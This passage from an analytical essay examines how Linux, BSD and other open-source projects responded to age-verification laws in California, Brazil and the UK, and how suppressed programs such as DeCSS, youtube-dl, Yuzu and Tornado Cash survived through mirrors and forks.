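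Mahinovs also suggested that a distribution might comply by offering an optional package for parents to install. This would suit volunteers very well, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act. Under the Act, the account setup interface must require an answer, but most people would never install the package and so would not have to give one.

Rainbolt also could not tell how the law applied to servers, virtual machines or systems without a graphical screen. It was unclear even whether the law applied when the main user was an adult, since the Act defines a "user" as a child and then provides a bracket for users of 18 and over. Old releases were another problem, because Debian 12 will receive extended support until 2033 and nobody knew whether Debian would care enough about Californian law to add a feature to that release.

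Some news reports treated Rainbolt's message as Ubuntu's plan, and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, corrected them. Jon Seager, its vice-president of engineering, called the thread "an informal conversation among Ubuntu community members" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *EFF, Ubuntu and Other Distros Discuss How to Respond to Age-Verification Laws*. Canonical had lawyers reviewing the Act but no concrete plans for how, "or even whether", to change Ubuntu. Edmundson's portal proposal, which Taylor also preferred, later replaced a formal version of Rainbolt's idea.

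Fedora's discussion was similar. Its project leader, Jef Spaleta, thought the easiest solution might be a local interface or an age field in the records that already link user names to ID numbers. It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding to the New Age Verification* describes another version, in which the installer writes the user's age bracket to a settings file that apps can read. In all these designs, the information stays on the computer and nobody checks whether it is true.

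### A measure its own author called pointless

Taylor called the archinstall prompt "hilariously pointless" and later stood by the phrase. Users can enter a false date, or avoid the question altogether by installing Arch by hand. Taylor disagreed with the laws, but thought that ignoring them would mean asking volunteers to risk thousands of dollars per child for work that probably earns them nothing. Taylor also thought that blocking downloads from the states concerned, as some people had suggested, would have been a terrible outcome.

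This is a fairly pure case of formal compliance, since Taylor did what the text seemed to require without believing that it would protect anybody. California's law required only a self-reported age, so a distribution that adopted all three pieces would have fully met its main duties. Any gap between the law's text and its purpose came from the bill Newsom signed, not from how Taylor complied.

Taylor's verdict is also a little too harsh. If a parent sets up the account and keeps the administrator password, the child cannot simply edit the date, and the signal is as accurate as the date the parent entered. The scheme fails when the child installs the system, knows the password or starts the computer from a USB stick. Children who use Linux are presumably better able than most to do one of these things.

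One argument for the field does not depend on the law. Dominik George, who founded the youth technology group Teckids, told systemd's developers that many parents keep their children off Linux because it lacks parental controls. These parents turn to Google's or Microsoft's family tools, which combine age limits with location tracking. George wanted to use the field to give workshop laptops sensible defaults for each age group, without blocking anything. As Taylor reports the argument, omitting the field would solve no problems, while including it might bring more children to Linux.

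George is probably right that the field could be useful, but someone would still have to write the parental controls. AB 1043 does not require them. The Senate removed the bill's provisions on parental controls, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Carl Richell, who runs the Linux computer maker System76, had a more basic objection. He argued that children learn computing from Linux because they can take all of it apart, and that a system which can deny them apps or administrator rights "breaks that".

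### Three grounds for refusing

The Linux projects that announced a refusal, or something close to one, gave different reasons. Some said they would not comply, some said the law did not apply to them, and some said they could not comply. The reason matters because it suggests what might make a project change course.

Ageless Linux is a script by the developer John McCardle that converts an installed copy of Debian. It neutralises the birthDate field and adds a stand-in age interface that returns no data. In its declaration, which lokamoka820 reposted in *Ageless Linux Emerges to Protest OS-Level Age Verification Laws*, the project accepts that Ageless Linux is an operating system under the Act and announces "full, knowing, and intentional noncompliance". That wording would make it difficult to plead negligence, so McCardle was in effect accepting liability at the $7,500 tier.

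The project's website explains how to give a child a computer running Ageless Linux, and has plans for a $12 device made for that purpose. McCardle asked whether anyone wanted to spend California's money "suing a person who handed a child a Linux USB drive", and promised to frame the receipt for any fine (Bonifield, 2026, *Linux devs are fighting the new age-gated internet*, The Verge). The protest was mostly symbolic, since no Linux distribution had yet shipped anything for the script to remove.

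Omarchy is a distribution by the Danish programmer David Heinemeier Hansson. It's FOSS reports that Hansson dismissed the California law with an insult and had no plans to respond to it. Adenix, a much smaller distribution, also said it would not add age checks. Unlike McCardle, neither project seems to have invited a lawsuit.

Garuda Linux is a volunteer distribution with servers in Finland and Germany, and it handles its donations in Germany. It's FOSS's *Garuda Linux Draws a Line on Age Verification as Arch Stays Silent* reproduces a statement by TNE, a team member who lives under Austrian law. TNE argued that California's law did not reach Garuda because the project had no operations there, and said it would comply with the laws of the places where it did operate. If the Californian authorities objected, they were "free to block Garuda Linux's Website in California". TNE accepted that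 System76 had to comply, because it sells computers in California with its own system installed.

Garuda's position is less defiant than some headlines suggested. Linuxiac's *Garuda Linux Says No to Age Verification Outside Legal Requirement* correctly reported that the team would not add age measures unless the law required it to. By its own reasoning, Garuda would have to comply if Germany or Finland passed a similar law.

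The small Irish company behind Zorin OS was more careful still. In its *Statement about age verification laws*, co-founder Artyom Zorin wrote that neither the company nor its founders had any physical presence in California, so there was "a possibility that this law may not be realistically enforceable". He added that this was not a lawyer's opinion. He claimed only that California might be unable to enforce the law, whereas TNE had claimed that it did not apply. The difference matters because American courts can sometimes hear cases against foreign businesses that deal with a state's residents, and the company sells a paid edition online, although a Californian judgment would still be hard to collect in Dublin.

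Zorin also wrote that it had "no plans" to introduce mandatory age or identity verification. In the same statement, it described California's requirement as closer to attestation, according to Linuxiac's *Zorin OS Says No to Mandatory Age Verification in Linux*. The company could therefore add an unverified birth-date prompt without contradicting itself. It appears on lists of distributions that refused, but "undecided" would be more accurate.

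One objection is that compliance is impossible. Some systems have no accounts to set up, so it is hard to see how their makers could ask for a user's age at account setup. The Assembly committee took this problem seriously enough to support wording that would exempt such systems. The more common complaint is a lack of money and time. The Open Source Initiative (2026) warned that laws of this kind could become so complex that only large vendors could keep up, and that smaller projects might shut down.

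Zorin told The Verge that if all operating systems had to include age checks, Linux users could simply remove them, and that exempting open source was the only workable solution. Users could indeed remove the checks, but AB 1043 requires a provider to supply the age question and the signal, and does not require anyone to stop users from deleting them. Anyone who distributes a modified version also becomes a provider, a role McCardle openly accepted.

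For an ordinary desktop distribution, "we cannot" is the weakest of the three reasons. Taylor and Edmundson did much of the design work in a few months, and other distributions can use it for free. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required real verification, or one that held the original author responsible for what others do with the code.

Many projects gave no reason because they had not decided. Arch Linux was "neither for nor against", a forum moderator wrote in *Official position on these new age verification laws*, and moderators were deleting new threads because earlier ones had got out of control. Users suspected that lawyers had advised silence, but nobody from Arch confirmed it. Developers of NixOS, another distribution, were waiting to see what the larger ones did. A project that waits is not yet refusing, because the law does not take effect until January.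 It will be refusing from then on if it still has users in California and has done nothing.

### Elephants, mice and fear

Much of the refusal rests on a belief that California will never bother to sue a volunteer. In *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy* (1998) and *Elephants and mice revisited* (2005), the American law professor Peter Swire explained why small actors online so often escape the law. His elephants are organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful and thick-skinned, but they cannot hide, so they usually have to comply. Mice are small, mobile and usually numerous. Each one is hard to stop because it can reopen after a host throws it off a server, or move offshore.

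Canonical and Red Hat are elephants in this sense, and so is System76, despite its size, because it sells hardware to Californians. Garuda looks more like a mouse. Mice also benefit because only one public office can enforce the Act, and it has limited staff and little to gain from suing a hobbyist. Some parents would probably sue if the Act allowed them to.

But Swire's mice were mostly spammers, virus writers and sites that copied music illegally, and they tried to hide their identities and assets. Linux maintainers generally sign their code, speak at conferences and publish where they keep their donations. Garuda is safe from California mainly because it is in Europe. A maintainer in Sacramento would be easy to find, and could rely only on the Attorney General giving priority to other cases.

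Distance may not protect Garuda forever. Swire listed several filters that keep most disputes over conflicting national laws out of court, including lack of jurisdiction and harmonisation, in which countries adopt the same rule and the conflict disappears. Bills modelled on California's had reached Colorado and Illinois by the spring of 2026, although Colorado's legislature exempted open-source systems before passing its version. If Europe adopted similar rules without an exemption, the volunteers there could no longer rely on being outside the law's jurisdiction.

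There is no known enforcement against a volunteer project. AB 1043's duties do not begin until January 2027, so there could hardly have been any under that Act. The belief that small projects are safe is therefore a prediction about how the law will be enforced. Yu, who analysed the Act for free-software developers, advised against relying on that belief. He argued that courts do consider which problem a statute was meant to solve, but that this does not entitle a project to ignore the text because it thinks lawmakers had large companies in mind.

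McCardle replied instead that the law can have an effect without being enforced. It "works by making small developers afraid", McCardle wrote, because defending even a frivolous case would cost more than most open-source projects spend in a year. TNE described volunteers who faced fines that could ruin them, or even jail if they defied a court order, while Linux users attacked them personally for trying to comply.

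The events of early 2026 mostly support McCardle. Taylor wrote code to comply with laws Taylor opposed, well before anyone could have sued, and gave liability as the reason. The volunteers behind Arch Linux 32, a version of Arch for older computers, blocked all of Brazil over a comparable law there. But Garuda carried on as before, and McCardle was not afraid. Fear seems to have most affected conscientious people who read the statute and thought about what could happen to them under it.

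Commercial pressure may well affect more projects than fear does. A contributor to *Age assurance laws*, a discussion at the volunteer-led desktop project KDE, argued that manufacturers do not want to sell slightly different computers in different states. If so, they would drop software that fails California's test from computers sold almost everywhere. Small distributions also take most of their code from large ones. The developers of elementary OS, which is based on Ubuntu, seemed to be counting on Ubuntu's solution. If Canonical adds an age prompt to Ubuntu's installer, every distribution that uses that installer will inherit the prompt, and volunteers who object will have to remove it.

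## Shutting out a country or state

A project that objects to a mandate but doesn't want to defy it can try to have no users in the place that imposed it. It can block visitors by network address, which shows roughly where they are. It can also add a licence term that bars residents, which makes their use unauthorised but doesn't stop them from downloading the software. Sanctions laws have led to a narrower exclusion, in which a project stays open to the public but removes particular people from its team.

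### Brazil's law and the projects that left

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent took effect on 17 March 2026, six months after the president signed it. The statute (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025) covers any information technology product or service aimed at children in Brazil or likely to reach them, wherever its makers are. Under Article 12, providers of operating systems and app stores must use "proportional, auditable and technically secure" measures to establish a user's age or age bracket, let parents set up supervision, and send apps an age signal. California requires only a stated age, but the word "auditable" suggests that Brazil's regulator might want evidence.

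The regulator, the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), can issue a warning with up to 30 days to fix the problem, or a fine of up to 10% of a group's Brazilian turnover. An offender without turnover faces a fine of R$10 to R$1,000 per registered user, up to R$50 million for each infringement. For a project with 5,000 registered users, that would be between R$50,000 and R$5 million. Most distributions don't register their users, so it is hard to say what user count the agency would use. The agency must also consider the offender's means.

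Two small volunteer projects shut Brazil out. MidnightBSD is a desktop system that Lucas Holt started from a copy of FreeBSD's code, and Arch Linux 32 keeps Arch running on processors as old as the Pentium 4. Correio Braziliense's *Sistemas deixam de operar com ECA Digital* (2026) quotes MidnightBSD as saying that it could never meet Brazil's demands because it was not a company and had no revenue to pay for verification services. Arch Linux 32 told Brazilian visitors that it could not serve their jurisdiction and lacked the resources for auditable age checks.

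Early reports overstated how many projects had pulled out of Brazil. Linuxiac's *Linux Distributions Begin Blocking Brazil Access Over New Digital Law* relied partly on Reddit discussions and named Bazzite, a Fedora-based system, as another project that had blocked Brazil or was considering it. A reader replied with a link to a post in which Bazzite blamed a configuration mistake. Other readers in Brazil said that Arch, Debian and Ubuntu still worked normally.

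Vince, a contributor to a FreeBSD mailing list, had considered a block twelve days before the law took effect. Vince's *Practical suggestions for resolving the Brazilian problem* (2026) called it the quickest option but "an extreme solution that will alienate the Brazilian user community". The alternative was to have FreeBSD's package tool detect Brazilian addresses and refuse updates until an adult administrator gave an email address and received a code. If a child then used the machine, the Brazilian administrator would be responsible instead of FreeBSD's developers.

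### Had the projects misread the law?

Paulo Henrique, a Brazilian developer who has used Linux since the 1990s, thought the panic came from people who had not read the statute. Henrique's *No, Brazil's "Felca Law" doesn't ban Linux* points out that Article 12 calls for proportional measures, that the government had not finished the detailed rules, and that only a court can suspend or prohibit a service. Linux also already has parental controls. For example, the GNOME desktop has been able to restrict apps by user account since 2020.

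These points are correct, but some of Henrique's other arguments are weaker. Henrique cites Article 39, which adjusts certain duties to a provider's size, as though it covered operating systems, but Article 12 is not on its list. The law also exempts functions essential to the internet, such as open protocols and technical standards, and Henrique argues that this covers the Linux kernel because most web servers run it. This argument is weak because the article that contains the exemption defines operating systems separately and counts them among the regulated products.

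MidnightBSD and its critics seem to have overstated the need for identity checks. The law's ban on self-declared ages is in Article 9, which applies to suppliers of products and content unsuitable for minors, and Article 12 contains no such ban. A government decree, Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), defines age assessment broadly enough to include estimates and indirect inference, though it is less clear that an unsupported statement of age would count.

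So the law did cover operating systems, and a cautious volunteer had some reason to worry, but the danger was not immediate. Correio Braziliense reported a six-month adjustment period before enforcement. ANPD announced its timetable only on 20 March (Palhares and Villela, *ECA Digital*, 2026) and consulted on advisory guidance until mid-June (Trench Rossi, *Public Consultation (Tomada de Subsídios) by ANPD regarding the Guidance*, 2026). In June, Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, asked ANPD to distinguish free systems from proprietary ones in its *NOTA PÚBLICA sobre o impacto do ECA Digital em sistemas operacionais*.

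The early blocks also look odd given the likely punishment. A foreign project with no money in Brazil would be hard to fine, but if it ignored a suspension, a court could order Brazilian network operators to block it. By blocking Brazil themselves, without a hearing, MidnightBSD and Arch Linux 32 brought about roughly the worst outcome they were likely to face in a Brazilian court.

### BigLinux builds the controls

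BigLinux is a volunteer distribution from Brazil, so blocking the country was hardly an option. With help from a lawyer on the team, it wrote a set of parental controls instead, and it dismissed the other projects' blocks as theatrical. An adult sets up the computer for a child and selects one of four age brackets. The software can then block apps, filter websites and limit screen time, and it keeps all its data on the computer. An icon shows the child that monitoring is active.

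BigLinux's *Comunicado à Comunidade* argues that the adult's declaration satisfies Article 12 without identity numbers or biometric checks. The decree gives this reading some support, because it defines self-declaration as information that users provide about themselves, and here a parent provides it. But nobody checks what the parent enters, so an auditor would have little to examine. The announcement doesn't mention the age signal for apps, which Article 12 also requires. ANPD has not endorsed BigLinux's interpretation.

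The maintainer, Bruno Gonçalves, called the controls the hardest program he had ever built, though not for technical reasons. He had published his first website at 12 and released BigLinux at 17, and he thought laws like this one would make it harder for children to do such things. The team still wants the law revised, but it has published the code for other distributions to use and offered the tool to Manjaro, a larger distribution that had warned its Brazilian users about the law.

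### MidnightBSD bars Californians, then writes the code

MidnightBSD's first licence ban applied to California. Linux Pro Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws* quotes the original clause, under which California residents were "not authorized to use MidnightBSD for desktop use" in the state from 1 January 2027. It adds that Adenix's distributions have a similar rule. MidnightBSD treated the clause as a placeholder until it had a better plan, according to sk's *MidnightBSD Excludes California from Desktop Use Due to Digital Age Assurance Act*.

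The project soon extended the ban to every place that requires operating systems to verify age. By March 2026 the licence named Brazil and California, with Colorado, Illinois and New York to follow if they passed their bills. The project also used the licence to urge users to ask their representatives to repeal or replace the laws. It's FOSS's *MidnightBSD Bans Users in Brazil and California, Warns More Regions Could Follow* doubted that the project could enforce the ban against users technical enough to run MidnightBSD.

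MidnightBSD excluded Brazilians on 8 March, according to Henrique. On 9 March the project proposed `aged`, a background service that stores users' ages and gives programs an age bracket. In *MidnightBSD Builds Tools to Comply With Age-Verification Laws*, sk observed that a regional ban was a poor long-term fit for a system that calls itself "The BSD for Everyone". Fla reports in *MidnightBSD 4.0.4 adds age verification, patches security flaw* that the tools reached users in version 4.0.4.

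An administrator sets each user's age or birth date, and the system treats the administrator as an adult by default. The package manager can refuse to install software rated for older users, which is more than California requires of an operating system. Ageless Linux, the protest project, found an error in the code that returns the age bracket to other programs. The code looked for a hyphen where the service had sent a comma, so programs would have misread most of the answers.

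Holt's project responded differently to two laws in the same month. It wrote a program called aged for California, where a parent can type in an age, but kept Brazil shut out because it believed that Brazil required identity checks. The developer wrote that aged "will not comply with Brazil". Yet on the day the Brazilian law took effect, MidnightBSD's *Age Verification* (2026), a page on the project's wiki, described Brazil's requirements as "unclear on how they apply to us". The expected burden of compliance probably explains most of the difference. Timing may also have mattered, since Brazil's law was about a week from taking effect when the project proposed aged, while California's was not due until January 2027.

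### Websites that block a whole population

Civitai, a model hub best known for image generators, stopped serving the United Kingdom on 24 July 2025, the day before the child-protection duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. The act regulates websites where users can post content, including foreign sites with enough of a connection to the UK. In a notice to British visitors, which a forum user copied into *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai blamed biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. It said its team was too small to manage all this and suggested that visitors write to their Member of Parliament.

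Civitai somewhat overstated the burden. Ofcom, the British regulator, accepts several kinds of age check that don't use biometrics, such as credit card checks. But sites with pornography need an effective check, and Civitai hosted a great deal of sexual material. Other forum users thought this explained the block better than the team's size did. The maximum fine, £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, would worry almost any small company.

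Ofcom has generally accepted sites blocking UK users. In October 2025 it closed its cases against four file-sharing services, including Krakenfiles, after they blocked British IP addresses (Ofcom, 2025). It said that such blocks had made people in the UK much less likely to encounter illegal or harmful content, but it kept the services on a watchlist and reserved the right to reopen the cases. It was stricter with a suicide forum whose blocking page had explained how to get around the block. The forum removed the advice, but Ofcom kept the investigation open to check that the block stayed in place. The message board 4chan did not block British users or answer Ofcom's requests for information, and Ofcom fined it £20,000.

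A small site can therefore satisfy Ofcom by blocking British IP addresses and not helping people evade the block, even if some people still do. Blocking costs the site little and gives Ofcom much of the protection it wanted, but it also cuts off adults who were doing nothing wrong.

In August 2025, Bluesky, a social network built on open-source software, blocked all of Mississippi after the US Supreme Court declined to suspend the state's age law. The law requires social networks to verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent for minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bluesky objected that it would have to identify every adult as well as every child, and said that a small team could not build such a system. Some people outside Mississippi also lost access because their mobile carriers routed their traffic through the state.

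Mastodon couldn't make the same decision because its thousands of servers have separate operators, and its founder, Eugen Rochko, noted that nobody could block Mississippi for the whole network. The non-profit behind the software said that it had no means of verifying ages and left each operator to decide how to respond. Mastodon was still subject to the law. The non-profit runs large servers of its own, and a volunteer with a few hundred users could also have to decide how to respond, with less help. Bluesky's block was limited too, since it covered only Bluesky's own app and other apps on the same open protocol could make their own choices. The block still mattered because nearly everyone used Bluesky's app.

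### Removing Russian maintainers from the Linux kernel

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from the file that lists who maintains each part of the code. The change didn't restrict who could use Linux. In the accompanying note, he cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that those removed could return if they supplied sufficient documentation, but he didn't specify the requirements or the documents. Linus Torvalds refused to reverse the change and suggested that many of the people complaining were Russian trolls.

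James Bottomley, another kernel developer, gave a proper explanation a few days later. US sanctions restrict dealings with listed companies and any companies they own or control. Anyone who worked for such a company could no longer appear in the maintainers file. On this account the rule depended on a person's employer, not their nationality, but the first note had left people to guess, and many of those removed had Russian email addresses. Bottomley hoped the removals would satisfy the US Treasury, so that the project wouldn't also have to remove code these developers had already contributed.

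In the 1990s, FreeS/WAN turned away American programmers to stay outside US law. The Linux kernel project later removed Russian maintainers to comply with US sanctions, because by then the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, employed both Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman. Sanctions could apply to the project through them, wherever its other contributors lived.

Russians could still use Linux after the removals, since its licence lets anyone download, change and redistribute the kernel. The removed developers lost their standing and their authority over code that some had looked after for years, which left the project with fewer people who knew particular drivers well. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate development community with other countries, which would have meant forking the kernel.

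### Territorial terms in model licences

Developers of open-weight models have used licences to exclude much larger places than California. Meta first did this with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, after saying that European regulation was too unpredictable for it to release models there that handle images as well as text. The terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withhold the licence for such models from any "individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in," the European Union. All the Llama 4 models handle images, so the exclusion covers the whole family. It does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

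Tencent's community licence for its Hunyuan models is broader. It excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its territory, and calls any use there "unlicensed and unauthorized". The ban also covers use of the models' output. Tencent's restriction depends on where the use takes place, whereas Meta's depends on where a person lives or a company is based. An engineer who lives in France could therefore run Hunyuan, but not Llama 4, on a business trip to Tokyo.

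Only some later releases have excluded territories. Tencent put the same three exclusions in its licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025. Earlier that year, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January, Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache licence in April, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence in August. Both are standard, permissive open-source licences with no territorial limits. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI faced the same European rules as Meta and Tencent, so those rules did not force developers to include a territorial bar.

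### What a licence bar does for the project

A licence bar is a rule between a project and its users, and it doesn't bind a regulator. California's law makes no exception for software that people use without permission. If a child in California ran MidnightBSD next year, the project could argue that it had not offered its software there and so had not been negligent. The state could reply that the project knew anyone could download the software and relied on a sentence that few people would read. No court has considered the question. The project's argument would be stronger if it also used an address block, because it would then have done something to keep Californians out.

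A licence bar has more effect under European Union law. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells the product there, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, with a provider's duties. The bar can therefore shift liability to a company that ignores it. Tencent's wording seems clear enough to do this, but Meta's is doubtful because it allows products containing Llama 4 to reach European end users.

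A project that bars a territory can no longer call its licence open source. The Open Source Definition says that a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Its official commentary discusses the similar case of export controls, and says that a licence may warn users about the law and remind them to obey it but "may not incorporate such restrictions itself". MidnightBSD's original California clause arguably also broke the rule against restricting particular uses, because it singled out desktop use.

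A project that builds on other people's code can add a residence rule to that code only if its licences allow new terms. MidnightBSD could bar Californians because most of the code it inherited has permissive licences, which do allow them. The bar applies only to the collection, though, and Californians can still use most of the individual files under their original licences. The Linux kernel's licence forbids distributors to add restrictions, so a Linux distribution can't lawfully impose a residence rule on the kernel it ships. It can still refuse downloads to a state or country, because no open-source licence obliges anyone to supply copies to everybody.

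A ban written into a licence also depends on the project to enforce it, since only a copyright holder can sue over a breach. MidnightBSD has no reason to sue a Californian for using its software. It wrote the clause to avoid legal action by the Attorney General, and presumably would not mind if users quietly ignored it.

### Whether blocks reduce use, and who pays for them

A block reduces use more when people need to return to a service often. Bluesky's users need its servers every day, so a block keeps affecting them. They can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place, and many people do. Proton, a Swiss VPN company, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when the Online Safety Act's age checks began. That figure reflects a rush to evade the checks, but it doesn't measure how many people gave up and went elsewhere.

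An operating system needs to contact its project's servers less often. If someone in São Paulo already runs Arch Linux 32, their computer will still work after a block, but they may stop receiving security fixes until they find a mirror or set up a VPN. Losing those fixes makes existing users less safe and does not protect children.

Once downloaded, a model's weights need no further contact with whoever released them. One person outside the territory can download the file and upload it elsewhere, and everyone else can use that copy indefinitely. Hubs would seldom prevent this, since very few downloads involve any conditions. A territorial bar on weights probably has little effect on hobbyists. It has much more effect on a German hospital or a Dutch university, whose lawyers read licences and whose staff would have to explain an unlicensed model to an auditor.

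Blocking therefore mostly hurts people who follow rules or lack the skill to get around the block. Arch Linux 32 runs on computers that newer systems no longer support, and Brazilians who depend on such machines are unlikely to have a spare one. Civitai lost its British audience, but a volunteer project with no sales loses almost no money by turning away a country, though it gives up future contributors and some goodwill. Exclusion is therefore tempting even when the legal risk is small. Legislators may hear little about it, because the people who lose access are seldom numerous or organised. Some projects try to change that by asking visitors, on the blocking page, to write to their representatives.

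## Copying and forking after removal orders

A project that blocks a country keeps its website, its developers and control over its code. A project under a removal order can lose its website and sometimes its developers, but the order rarely destroys every copy of the code. Since 2000, film studios, record companies, Nintendo and the US Treasury have each tried to suppress a published program, and copies of all these programs still exist. The programs differ much more in whether anyone kept improving them.

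### Mirrors, maintained forks and protest forks

Developers use the word "fork" loosely, partly because of GitHub. GitHub's Fork button copies a project into the user's own account, usually so that the user can prepare a change and offer it to the original project. *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning* (DeVault, 2019) describes an older usage, in which people who forked a project renamed it, committed to maintaining it independently and encouraged contributors to join them. DeVault says this was usually traumatic for everyone involved.

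Copies made after a removal order include mirrors, maintained forks, and protest forks, which people announce mainly to object to a decision. A reasonable test is to check after a year whether the copy still receives fixes, has users, and has attracted new contributors. A maintained fork should meet all three criteria. A mirror gets no fixes and needs no contributors, so the only relevant check is whether people can still download it. Protest forks often get most of their attention in the first week and fail the test, but some become maintained forks.

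For ordinary users, the fixes matter most. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how forks and originals drift apart, warns that people who depend on a stale fork may unknowingly run vulnerable code. Few copies of suppressed programs would meet the stricter standard in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012), which counts something as a fork only if it has a new name, its own branch of the code, its own website and mailing lists, and a separate group of developers.

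### DeCSS and a library in France

DeCSS is a small program that decrypts films on DVDs. According to The IT Law Wiki, in September 1999 the fifteen-year-old Norwegian Jon Johansen and two other people figured out how the encryption worked. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published the program on the website of the hacker magazine *2600*. The studios relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that bans distributing tools designed to get around copy protection.

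A judge in New York ordered Corley to take DeCSS down in January 2000. Corley did so, but linked to other sites that had it and encouraged readers to set up more. The final order, that August, therefore prohibited knowingly linking to DeCSS as well as posting it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the order in November 2001. Like the Sixth Circuit in Junger's encryption case, it accepted that code is speech. But it held that section 1201 targets what a program does rather than what its author has to say, and that Congress has more freedom to regulate what programs do. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* treats the case as the law's first constitutional test.

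The order covered Corley and anyone acting with him. It did not cover the many mirrors elsewhere, and people went on to print the code on T-shirts. The trial judge had rejected the argument that it was too late to stop DeCSS. The same argument worked in California, where the DVD industry sued under trade secret law. An appeals court there threw out a preliminary injunction in 2004, largely because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Mass copying can destroy a trade secret, but it is no defence under section 1201, which forbids distribution however many others are doing it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

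DeCSS itself hardly developed any further. Most Linux users who want to play a DVD rely on libdvdcss, a separately written library that also decrypts DVDs. VideoLAN, the French non-profit behind the VLC media player, has hosted the library in France since 2001 and was still releasing new versions twenty years later. French law also protects copy controls, but it is more permissive toward software that has to work with other products, and nobody seems to have sued VideoLAN over the library.

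Debian does not include libdvdcss but offers a small package that downloads the source code from VideoLAN's server and compiles it on the user's machine. This is much like how Debian used its foreign archive in the 1990s, except that someone else now runs the foreign server and Debian distributes only the instructions for using it.

### youtube-dl: removed for 24 days

On 23 October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program that saves copies of online videos, after a notice from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). The RIAA argued that the tool's "clear purpose" included copying music without permission. It also relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. Fewer than 2% of the DMCA notices GitHub processes concern circumvention, according to its *Standing up for developers*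 (2020).

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which pointed out that many reporters use youtube-dl, noted that people could still download it from the project's own site. But the project had lost the hub where volunteers reported bugs and proposed changes. Users uploaded the code to new GitHub repositories in response. GitHub threatened to ban them permanently, but TechNadu's *YouTube-DL Has Returned on GitHub and It’ll Stay There* describes the threat as not very effective.

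GitHub restored youtube-dl on 16 November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had written on the developers' behalf, arguing that the YouTube code was not a protected lock and that youtube-dl in any case used it as YouTube intended. The developers also removed some tests that referred to specific copyrighted videos, although EFF maintained that the references were lawful. GitHub had already reinstated one fork whose owner had made similar changes, so that fork was back online shortly before the original.

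GitHub also changed its procedure, promising to have technical and legal experts review each circumvention claim, to leave a project up when the claim was ambiguous, and to contact the owner before removing anything. It put $1 million into a legal defence fund for developers. These policies are voluntary, and a smaller host might not be able to afford them. In 2023, after three record companies sued, a Hamburg court ruled against Uberspace, the small German company that hosted youtube-dl's website, but the program remained on GitHub.

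By then many users had moved to a fork called yt-dlp, which easily passes the one-year test, with frequent releases, many contributors and probably more users than the original. The RIAA's takedown contributed little to this, because yt-dlp grew out of an earlier fork by people who thought youtube-dl was accepting changes too slowly.

### Yuzu and its successors

Yuzu was an emulator, a program that let ordinary computers run Nintendo Switch games. Nintendo sued Yuzu's makers in February 2024, again under section 1201, arguing that the emulator was useful only to people who got around the games' encryption. About a week later, the makers agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop work on Yuzu and surrender their web address. They also ended Citra, their emulator for an older console. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled after a contested hearing on whether Yuzu was illegal.

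Yuzu was open source, but its makers were not typical volunteers. They had an American company, Tropic Haze, and according to Nintendo's complaint they took in about $30,000 a month from supporters. This gave Nintendo an obvious defendant with something to lose.

Thousands of people had copies of Yuzu. A fork called Suyu appeared within days, and moved to its own server after GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, removed it within weeks. That spring, after a single notice from Nintendo, GitHub took down more than 8,500 copies of Yuzu. It could do this quickly because it records which repositories were made from others with its Fork button.

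Suyu never really replaced Yuzu. Ryujinx, an independently written emulator that might have benefited from Yuzu's end, closed in October 2024 after Nintendo approached its lead developer. Later forks of Yuzu did better, including Citron and then Eden, which former Citron developers started in 2025. People were still improving Yuzu's code more than a year after the settlement, but they had changed names, teams and hosts several times to keep going. They also had to work without the original developers, whom the settlement barred from helping.

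### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash pools deposits of cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. Some people use it for ordinary privacy and others to launder stolen money. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain as a set of smart contracts, which are programs that the whole network executes. Its developers made the main contracts immutable, so nobody, including the developers, could change or delete them.

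The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 for laundering the proceeds of cybercrime, including thefts by a North Korean hacking group. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with Tornado Cash. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), GitHub then took down the main repository and the primary developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University, published a copy of the code for teaching and research, and EFF represented him. In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not forbid people to publish or discuss the code, and GitHub restored the repository.

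Taking down the repository could not have stopped Tornado Cash, which was already running on thousands of computers, but the sanctions did reduce its use. According to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether, then worth more than $80 million, on the day of the announcement. Ethermine, the mining group that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling them. Some users seem to have moved to a rival mixer.

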